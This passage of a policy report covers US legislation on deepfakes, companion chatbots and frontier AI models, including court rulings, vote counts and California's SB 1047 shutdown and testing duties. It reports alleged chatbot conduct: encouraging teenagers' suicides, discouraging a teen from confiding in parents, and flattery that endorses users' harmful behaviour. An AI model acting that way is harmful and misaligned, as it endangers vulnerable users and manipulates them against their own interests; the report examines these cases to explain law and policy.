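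The scandal seems to have led the chamber that already agreed to act sooner, without changing the other chamber's position. It also exposed the same gap in federal law as the nudify letters. The law could already punish a user who published an image, and from May 2026 it would require X to remove images on request, but it did not prohibit xAI from offering the tool.

On 7 May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI nudification, with 197 legislators in favor and one opposed. The law lets the state fine technology companies that enable people to create fake nudes of real people, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) explains. Unlike most deepfake laws, it places a duty on developers, so by Wilson's account it should have been hard to pass.

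xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, first on 31 July and again about a month later. He reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner. The ruling leaves open whether the ban is constitutional, but the state can enforce it while the case continues. Women and girls were also suing xAI over Grok's images in California and Arkansas. In a brief opposing the company's request, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mentioned more than half a billion dollars set aside for possible losses from those and other claims.

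The 197–1 vote is the best evidence in the deepfake cases that legislators will put duties on AI developers when the victims are visible. But most big developers already blocked such images, so the ban changed little for them and gave them no reason to oppose it. xAI had a great deal to lose, but it didn't sue until eleven weeks after enactment. The vote therefore doesn't show what legislators would have done if several large companies had lobbied hard against the bill.

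### Bans and labels for election deepfakes

States began legislating on both intimate and election deepfakes in 2019. That year Virginia added fake images to its existing offence of sharing intimate images, and Texas made it a crime to publish, within 30 days of an election, a deceptive video meant to harm a candidate. By the end of 2025, 26 states had laws on deceptive AI content in elections, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026).

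Most of these laws let people publish a deceptive deepfake if they label it. Gueorguieva and colleagues counted 24 states with labelling requirements, nearly all limited to "materially deceptive" content. Oregon's law covers an altered recording that would leave a reasonable person with a materially different understanding than the original would. Wisconsin's is wider, covering AI content meant to influence an election even if it deceives nobody. The rules usually apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before the vote.

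A ban makes it an offence to publish the material, even with a label. Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is a deepfake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. California's AB 2839 banned most people from distributing deceptive election deepfakes but allowed parody, and candidates' deepfakes of themselves, if they carried a label. The ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases lasted until 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

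Congress did not follow with a comparable law. In 2024 a Senate committee approved bills by Klobuchar to ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates and to require labels on AI-made political advertisements. When Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass them by unanimous consent, Republicans objected, arguing that the bills would restrict legitimate political speech. The objection blocked the bills because Democratic leaders didn't use scarce floor time to overcome it. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, proposed another labelling law.

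The agencies had narrower powers and disagreed about how far those powers reached. They found it much easier to apply old rules to AI than to agree on new ones. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule and said that an existing ban on impersonating candidates applied to AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters and telephone calls, used an old law against robocalls to ban AI voices in them. It also proposed making broadcasters disclose AI in political advertisements, but did not adopt the rule before the 2024 election. The proposal went no further after Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had opposed it, became chairman in January 2025.

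### The court cases in California and Minnesota

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but Governor Newsom denounced it and called for a law against misleading AI videos, Legal Newsline reported. On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

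Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 two weeks later and struck it down in August 2025. His opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, began with how the law treated speakers and content differently. The law covered only speech about candidates and elections, punished deepfakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, and gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than it gave Kohls.

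Under the First Amendment, a law that discriminates in this way must pass strict scrutiny. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it. California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can endanger elections and mentioned robocalls in which a fake President Biden told people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary.

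California failed the second requirement. Mendez thought the state could have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or to lies that actually cause intimidation or interference. Victims of the worst deepfakes could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. An expert for the state testified that false videos spread too fast for anyone to correct them, but the challengers' expert pointed to crowdsourced fact-checks on X. Mendez found that California had not shown that such alternatives were inadequate.

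The state also argued that AB 2839 resembled old exceptions to free speech, such as defamation and fraud. Mendez rejected the comparison because defamation and fraud require someone to have suffered harm. AB 2839 applied to content "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it let anyone who received a deepfake sue, however little it had affected them.

The label requirement did not save California's law. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that the judge concluded a compelled disclaimer would "kill the joke", and that the disclaimer California required was too big to fit on his videos. A law would probably stand a better chance if it required only a small label, and only on paid advertisements that viewers might mistake for real.

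AB 2655, which gave platforms 72 hours to remove a reported deepfake, failed for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez held that AB 2655 made platforms responsible for other people's videos, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X was among the companies that challenged the law (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed, and the two sides were still exchanging briefs about AB 2655 in March 2026.

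The TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes a very similar duty with a shorter deadline, and X's chief executive went to the White House to celebrate it. Part of the difference is legal, since Congress can impose duties that Section 230 stops states from imposing. The subject also matters, because a platform can usually tell whether an image is sexual, and hardly any of its users will defend posting fake nudes. Deciding whether a political video is deceptive or satirical is harder, and half the audience may object to the platform's decision.

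Minnesota's election law has survived so far, mostly without a ruling on whether it violates free speech. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Frank applied the same reasoning to xAI later that year. X brought its own case, and Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim. FindLaw explains that she found no sign that the law had injured X or was likely to, because it punishes people who spread deepfakes knowingly or recklessly. X's First Amendment claim remained undecided because the court had put it on hold until Kohls and Franson's appeal ended, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake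 case* (2025).

Intimate-image laws have done better under the same test. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny to the state's ban on sharing real intimate images and upheld it. Such laws include nearly all the elements that Mendez found missing from AB 2839, among them an injured person, a concrete harm and a limit on who can bring a case. Bans on fake images are harder to defend, because fakes reveal nothing private about the victim's body. Even so, an identifiable victim helps a law in court as well as in the legislature. Psychological accounts of the identifiable victim effect tend to leave out its role in court.

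### What the disclosure laws achieved

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether the election laws changed what campaigns do. They collected websites, posts on X and emails from 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, then ran software that estimates whether AI produced a text or an image. The software flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images.

Only one campaign website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content. The researchers found no disclosure by a candidate or by the platform in 505 posts on X with images that the software had flagged. Candidates have a reason not to disclose AI use, since an experiment cited in the study found that voters trust a candidate less after seeing an AI label.

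The researchers compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, because states with election laws differ from other states in many ways that would make a direct comparison misleading. They also accounted for nationwide changes from year to year. Across all offices, they found no association between the laws and the amount of AI content. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content where a law applied, but candidates for state and city office did not. The researchers warn that the federal result does not show that the laws caused the change.

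The image findings are less certain than the study suggests. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 images, half of them made by AI. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of the whole set, or about 18 of the 170 real images, which is roughly one in ten. In the campaign material it flagged only 6.1% of images. Many of the flagged images may therefore have been ordinary photographs with nothing to disclose.

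The laws also never required a label on most of this material, such as a policy page drafted with AI or a poster brightened with it, because it deceives nobody. The study excluded video, where a damaging deepfake is most likely to appear, and covered only what candidates published themselves, though a deepfake may come from a supporter or a stranger. It therefore doesn't establish whether the laws deterred the deceptive deepfakes that legislators had in mind, but it does show that they produced no general habit of disclosure. The researchers found no litigation that would settle which uses the laws cover, and election boards often lack the technical skill to detect violations.

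### Whether politicians were protecting themselves

Laws on intimate and election deepfakes both spread widely, but the usual explanations fit the intimate deepfake laws much better. Mani and Berry could describe what had happened to them, and legislators could add a few words to an existing criminal statute. An election deepfake harms a candidate, who is a public figure, and voters in general, most of whom will never know whether it influenced them. The most similar existing laws, on defamation and fraud, were not close enough to extend in the same way.

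Legislators may have been protecting themselves. Any candidate can imagine an opponent releasing a fake video of them the weekend before the vote. A mayoral candidate in Louisiana blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake advertisement. Newsom called for legislation after a parody of a fellow Democrat, and the law he signed punished deepfakes that hurt candidates but not those that flattered them. Incumbents may also have less to lose from restrictions. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that incumbents' campaigns used about 20% less AI content than challengers' did, though both used little.

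Self-interest may explain why election deepfakes got legislators' attention so quickly, but it doesn't explain why 26 states have passed laws against them and Congress has not. Members of Congress are at least as exposed as state legislators, but one objecting senator or a reluctant chairman can hold up a bill there. Exposure didn't get the DEFIANCE Act through the House either, although Ocasio-Cortez has spoken publicly about seeing a sexual deepfake of herself. Nor does every legislator support these laws. Franson, who sued to overturn Minnesota's election-deepfake law, is a legislator herself.

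The election laws cast doubt on two explanations of why frontier bills stalled, that the harms were still uncertain and that there were no identifiable victims. Half the states passed election laws even though both were largely true of election deepfakes. Texas and California legislated as a precaution in 2019, before a deepfake had done serious damage in an American election, and there were no private victims comparable to Mani. Like most intimate-deepfake laws, the election laws imposed no requirements on the companies that build AI.

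## Bills on chatbots and child safety

Chatbot bills put duties on developers, as frontier bills do, but bereaved parents campaigned for the chatbot bills. These bills are therefore a test of whether visible victims can get a bill passed over the opposition of the companies it regulates.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a companion chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. She claims that the company lured him in with addictive design and inappropriate material, and that the bot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died, according to the Office of Senator Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

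Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, discouraged him from confiding in them and offered to draft a suicide note. The Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) says the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. That count does not separate replies that encouraged him from replies that told him to get help. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana, in Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

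Nobody disputes that these teenagers died or that they used chatbots, but the companies' responsibility is an allegation. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case, so no jury decided whether her claims were true. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Politicians have sometimes presented such allegations as fact. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Padilla's office about a later bill, states that Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

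The parents reached legislators quickly. Garcia testified at several hearings in California in 2025, and in September she and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told their stories to a US Senate subcommittee. Within weeks of the lawsuit, Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, wrote to every member of the California legislature about Adam's death. The FTC began investigating seven technology companies. Attorneys general from 42 states later wrote to the major developers about chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions.

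### Two California bills with the same victims

On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom signed one chatbot bill, Padilla's SB 243, and a few hours later vetoed another, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

SB 243 mostly requires chatbot operators to make disclosures and prepare for emergencies. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer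 Protection's analysis of the bill that came next, describes these provisions.

SB 243 is weaker than some of its supporters suggested. Garcia said that a chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide, but the law requires a protocol, which can't guarantee that result. The extra rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a company that doesn't ask for it has fewer obligations.

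AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations. That is a very demanding test for a language model, because its developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly prove that they will never occur. A cautious company might have decided that the only safe course was to exclude everyone under 18.

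Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. He supported the bill's aim but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally amount to a ban on minors using these tools. He promised to work on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

SB 243 had passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3. The legislature had also passed AB 1064, which had sympathetic supporters. Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Adam Raine's parents were among those who had spent weeks urging Newsom to sign it.

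SB 243 and AB 1064 concerned the same kind of victims and went before the same legislature and governor, so the identifiable victim effect can't explain why only SB 243 became law. The difference in what they required is a much better explanation. An operator could comply with SB 243 and keep all its customers, while AB 1064 put its whole business with teenagers at risk. Newsom praised AB 1064's aims when he vetoed it, as he had done a year earlier with SB 1047, the frontier bill. The parents' campaign did not make him any more willing to sign a bill he thought went too far.

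### How the vetoed bill came back

After the veto, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, planned to go directly to voters. It joined OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, in backing a ballot measure that would have created a full set of rules for chatbots. Other child-safety and civil-society groups objected to the measure and to how its backers had drafted it, and said the legislature should handle the matter. Common Sense Media and OpenAI later dropped the measure.

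Two bills then adopted the measure's framework. Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks introduced AB 2023 in the Assembly, where the privacy committee approved it 13 to 2, and Padilla introduced SB 1119 in the Senate. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, testified for both. The efforts merged when Bauer-Kahan and Wicks became joint authors of SB 1119, which supporters called Adam's Law. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

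| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on minors' access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Disclosure and a self-harm protocol | None | Signed, October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbot for minors if it could foreseeably do listed harms | Possible exclusion | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| SB 1119 | Risk assessments, audits, parental settings and reasonable measures against listed harms | Access with time limits | Signed, September 2026 |

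SB 1119 requires far more of companies than SB 243 did. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must pay for independent audits whose findings go to the state attorney general. Only a parent can change the default settings, which restrict notifications, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the time a child spends with it. The June version set time limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and let prosecutors seek penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

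The law also revives much of AB 1064's list of harmful outputs and adds to it. It covers self-harm, sexual material, romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that draws a child away from family and friends. The law removes Newsom's main objection to AB 1064 by holding a company liable for failing to take reasonable measures against these outputs, rather than requiring it to show that its chatbot is incapable of them.

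The legislature also narrowed the bill over the summer. The June version would have required operators to notify a parent with a linked account whenever a child's activity showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, including financial harm and severe emotional harm. The final version requires notice when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows that the child has already self-harmed. Families can sue over some violations, such as a missing crisis referral, but no longer all of them. Wicks said negotiations with stakeholders had lasted months.

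In July a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce considered the bill too prescriptive and opposed it unless the legislature amended it. TechNet, another industry group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. Several children's groups thought it too weak. OpenAI supported it, saying that it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

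SB 1119 is evidence against the view that only light duties pass, because it requires independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from their frontier bill the year before. It is weaker evidence that the parents defeated the industry. The framework came from a ballot measure that OpenAI had helped write, so the best-known company it regulates had accepted the basic terms before the legislature considered them. Companies also had other reasons to accept a law they found tolerable. Families were suing them, and weeks before the signing Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had designed its platforms to addict children, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

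### The laws in other states

Most of the chatbot laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 share the core requirements of the 2025 laws in California and New York, which are disclosure and rules on self-harm and sexual content. Washington's law, a typical example, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and operators to detect and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm.

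The parties disagree about how much control parents should have. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Age verification requires all users, including adults, to prove their age, for instance with an identity document or a face scan. Michigan's Senate passed a bill in April that would require providers to check ages and limit the features they offer children. California's SB 1119 uses a less intrusive method, in which operators rely on an age bracket sent to them under a separate 2025 law, also by Wicks.

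Other differences matter more to companies. Oregon lets individuals sue. Georgia's law does not exempt chatbots built into other platforms, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups. Such an exemption can determine whether a law covers the most widely used products. McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, have been helping to write state bills while trying to exclude some of their main products.

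Engine calls Tennessee's SB 1493 the most aggressive law of the session. By its account, the law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to do things as ordinary as simulating human conversation or giving emotional support, and lets people sue for $150,000. Engine has an interest in making the law sound unworkable, but even a narrower offence of this kind would go well beyond requiring disclosure. In the same session, Tennessee also enacted a law that only commissions a study of chatbot regulation.

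New York's 2025 law relied on warnings, but in June 2026 the legislature voted unanimously for a bill to prohibit companion chatbots for anyone under 18. The bill would let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). It still needed the governor's signature. The bill goes further than AB 1064, which would have let minors use any companion chatbot that met its safety test.

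Legislators in at least two large states were ready to restrict chatbots themselves, by wide margins in New York. Unanimous votes are a poor guide to what becomes law, perhaps because a legislator can vote for a popular ban and leave the governor to worry about the consequences.

### The KIDS Act in the House

Members of Congress agreed at least as widely as state legislators on who the victims were, but they split over how to protect them. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills on social media, games, private messaging and AI chatbots into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The committee approved the package 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reported that talks between the parties had broken down and that Democrats objected to the package's preemption of state laws. Frank Pallone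 of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the package would leave children less safe and accused Republicans of "handing Big Tech a giant gift", according to The Washington Times (2026).

By late June Pallone was defending the bill. He and the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had agreed to add privacy protections for minors and to let states enact stricter laws. House leaders then brought the package up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for bills that few members oppose. Passage requires two thirds of those voting.

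The vote on 29 June was 267 to 117. With 384 members voting, the threshold was 256, so the bill passed with 11 votes to spare:

- 267 + 117 = 384
- 384 × 2/3 = 256
- 267 − 256 = 11

The bill would have failed if 12 supporters had voted no, or if another 17 opponents had turned up to vote. The same House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which dealt with a single harm, with two votes against.

Senators objected mainly to the House bill's lack of a duty of care. The bill would make platforms adopt "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a short list of dangers: physical threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would make them take reasonable steps to prevent a longer list of harms, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. Roughly, a company could comply with the House bill by having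 a decent policy, but complying with KOSA would require designing its product with enough care. An industry source said in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) that companies were more used to the House standard.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and KOSA's lead sponsor, said that without a duty of care the companies would keep putting profit before children's safety. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate". But fifteen children's and medical groups wrote in support of the KIDS Act.

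Preemption divided people differently. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House bill would help social media companies get lawsuits thrown out, including suits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone replied that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could pass and enforce stronger laws, even ones with a duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). His reply addresses new state laws better than it addresses Cantwell's concern about lawsuits.

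Meanwhile, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for the president's support for KOSA. Child-safety groups were uneasy about giving up state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*.

KOSA's duty of care applies mainly to social media, games, messaging and streaming. But the House put its chatbot rules in the same package as its version of KOSA, so the rules could not pass until the dispute over social media ended. A state legislature avoids this problem by passing a separate chatbot bill.

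### The Senate's own bills

After parents held a rally in May 2026, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz publicly promised to take up the Senate's bills (Legis1, 2026). On 5 August the committee approved four of them by voice vote, as parents in the room held up pictures of their dead children. The four were KOSA, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*).

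The CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, gives parents the central role. A minor would need a parent's consent to open an account. A family account would let parents oversee the child's activity, limit time and switch off notifications and reward features. Companies would have to apply their strongest safety settings to minors by default, refer suicidal users to crisis services and, if a minor's account was linked to a parent's, notify the parent, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

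The SAFE KIDS Act puts more of the burden on developers. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 June. The bill closely resembles SB 1119. It would require risk assessments before release, annual independent audits and parental notification, and it would ban chatbots that imitate emotion to isolate children. It would also ban advertising to children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August the committee added several of the bill's provisions to the CHATBOT Act, according to the Office of Senator Curtis.

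The GUARD Act is the most restrictive of the federal chatbot bills. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025, the month after the parents testified. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It was not among the four bills the Commerce Committee approved.

Like California's legislators, the committee softened bills. The Youth AI Privacy Act, by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep memories of their conversations. The committee removed the provision letting individuals sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer memory, which could help a child learning a language, while Cantwell thought unlimited memory was dangerous. A fifth bill, requiring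 pornography sites to verify ages, got a 15–13 vote but did not advance because too few senators were present.

The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in the previous Congress, but it died in the House. About three quarters of senators have sponsored the current version. All four bills still needed a vote of the full Senate and then an agreement with the House before this Congress ends.

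Congress passed none of these bills, which suggests that visible victims are not enough. Parents got hearings, a public promise from a chairman and committee votes without recorded opposition. They had much less influence over which of several rival bills passed, partly because every side could claim to be acting for them. Cantwell wanted the House to slow down and hear from families, while Guthrie presented his bill as an important step in protecting children.

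### Objections to the chatbot bills

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for chatbot rules, but objects to the rules legislators have chosen. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children, and warns against moral panic. Ambrose contends that legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans, although chatbots work differently. Under these measures, Ambrose argues, children would lose a useful tool and adults would have to prove their age.

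Ambrose wants parents to mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps can recognise a minor without collecting identity documents. SB 1119's age signal is fairly similar, though Ambrose wants the flag to be optional. She opposes several parts of SB 1119, including its time limits, ban on targeted advertising and rules against flattery. Her argument is strongest on age checks, where the burden on adults is plain, and weaker on flattery. The California committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Participants who had used a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair their quarrels and trusted the chatbot more. Flattery therefore has a documented effect on users and is reasonable to regulate, although the study doesn't show that it contributes to suicides.

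The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects to the bill on civil-liberties grounds. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) agrees that Congress should look at how minors use AI but criticises the bill as a uniform federal answer to questions that families and schools are still working out. A teenager who needs a parent's consent to open an account can't use a chatbot privately, whatever the parent is like. Cruz replies that the bill gives parents more control. It does give more control to parents who want to supervise closely, but it doesn't help a teenager who has good reason to hide a question from them.

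EFF also objects that the KIDS Act would encourage platforms to check users' ages. The bill does not explicitly require age verification, but platforms would owe duties to anyone they "know" is a minor, and Mullin expects them to start collecting licences, passports or face scans to avoid liability. McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, called the package an attempt to control people's browsing and private messages. House negotiators removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent just before the vote, which meets part of the concern but leaves platforms with an incentive to check ages.

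The duty of care raises the hardest free-speech question. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said KOSA would let the government define lawful speech as dangerous to minors. Markey, who supports regulating chatbots, feared that officials could turn the law against LGBTQ+ young people (Office of Senator Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). KOSA's sponsors answer that the bill regulates design, such as endless scrolling, not what people post.

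That reply works reasonably well for social media, where a platform can stop a feed from scrolling without deleting anyone's post. It works less well for chatbots, because they mainly produce text, so a rule about how a chatbot behaves is usually a rule about what it may write. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. If other courts disagree, SB 1119's rules on flattery and roleplay will be much harder to defend than its audits and crisis referrals.

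## State bills on frontier models, from veto to enactment

State legislatures passed four frontier-model bills between 2024 and 2026, even though no bereaved parents campaigned for them. The bills were SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In both states, the governor blocked demanding rules that the legislature had accepted.

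### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover very few models. The bill applied to a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It also covered large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

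The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a crime that a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. The bill set no number for "mass casualties", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

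Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It would also have needed a safety plan that explained how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check. The public would have seen the plan with trade secrets removed, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

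Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Releasing the model would have been illegal if an unreasonable risk remained. This ban was the most demanding part of the bill, because it would have let the state challenge a company's decision to sell its main product.

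Several duties would have continued after release. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement about the model's risks. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Firms that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers buying enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

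The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with its competitors' plans. The largest fines would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. They would have applied only if the violation had injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations.

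The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Kris Yotam Wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of the members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

### The veto and the arguments over SB 1047

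Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also acknowledged that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected to the evidence behind the bill and to its criteria for which models to regulate.

He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. This is unusually direct evidence that he saw certainty about the risks as the difference between the harm-specific laws he signed and the frontier bill he rejected.

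The bill's supporters replied that the evidence might come too late. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a dangerous gamble. Newsom's position is consistent only if useful evidence can appear before a disaster, as it can when a company tests whether its model would help someone build a weapon. But SB 1047 would have required such tests, so a lack of evidence was a better argument against its ban on release than against the whole bill.

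Newsom also thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. And he objected that the bill applied the same strict standards to large models doing basic tasks as to those making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

Size is a crude measure of a model's danger, but companies can estimate their training costs in advance, and a high threshold exempts universities and startups. The bill also let a state agency update the computing threshold, though models costing less than $100 million to train would have stayed exempt however dangerous they were. Regulating by use would do little about the risks the bill addressed, since a person planning a biological attack would not disclose that purpose.

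Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later suggests that the size threshold was not his decisive objection. The law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would miss the small, dangerous models he had warned about. In his defence, a law that only requires companies to explain their precautions is less likely to persuade the public that the state has the technology under control.

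Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download and change them. The developer can't recall those copies or stop people from removing their safeguards. A shutdown duty covering every copy would have made publishing weights impossible, but the final bill applied the duty only to copies the developer controlled.

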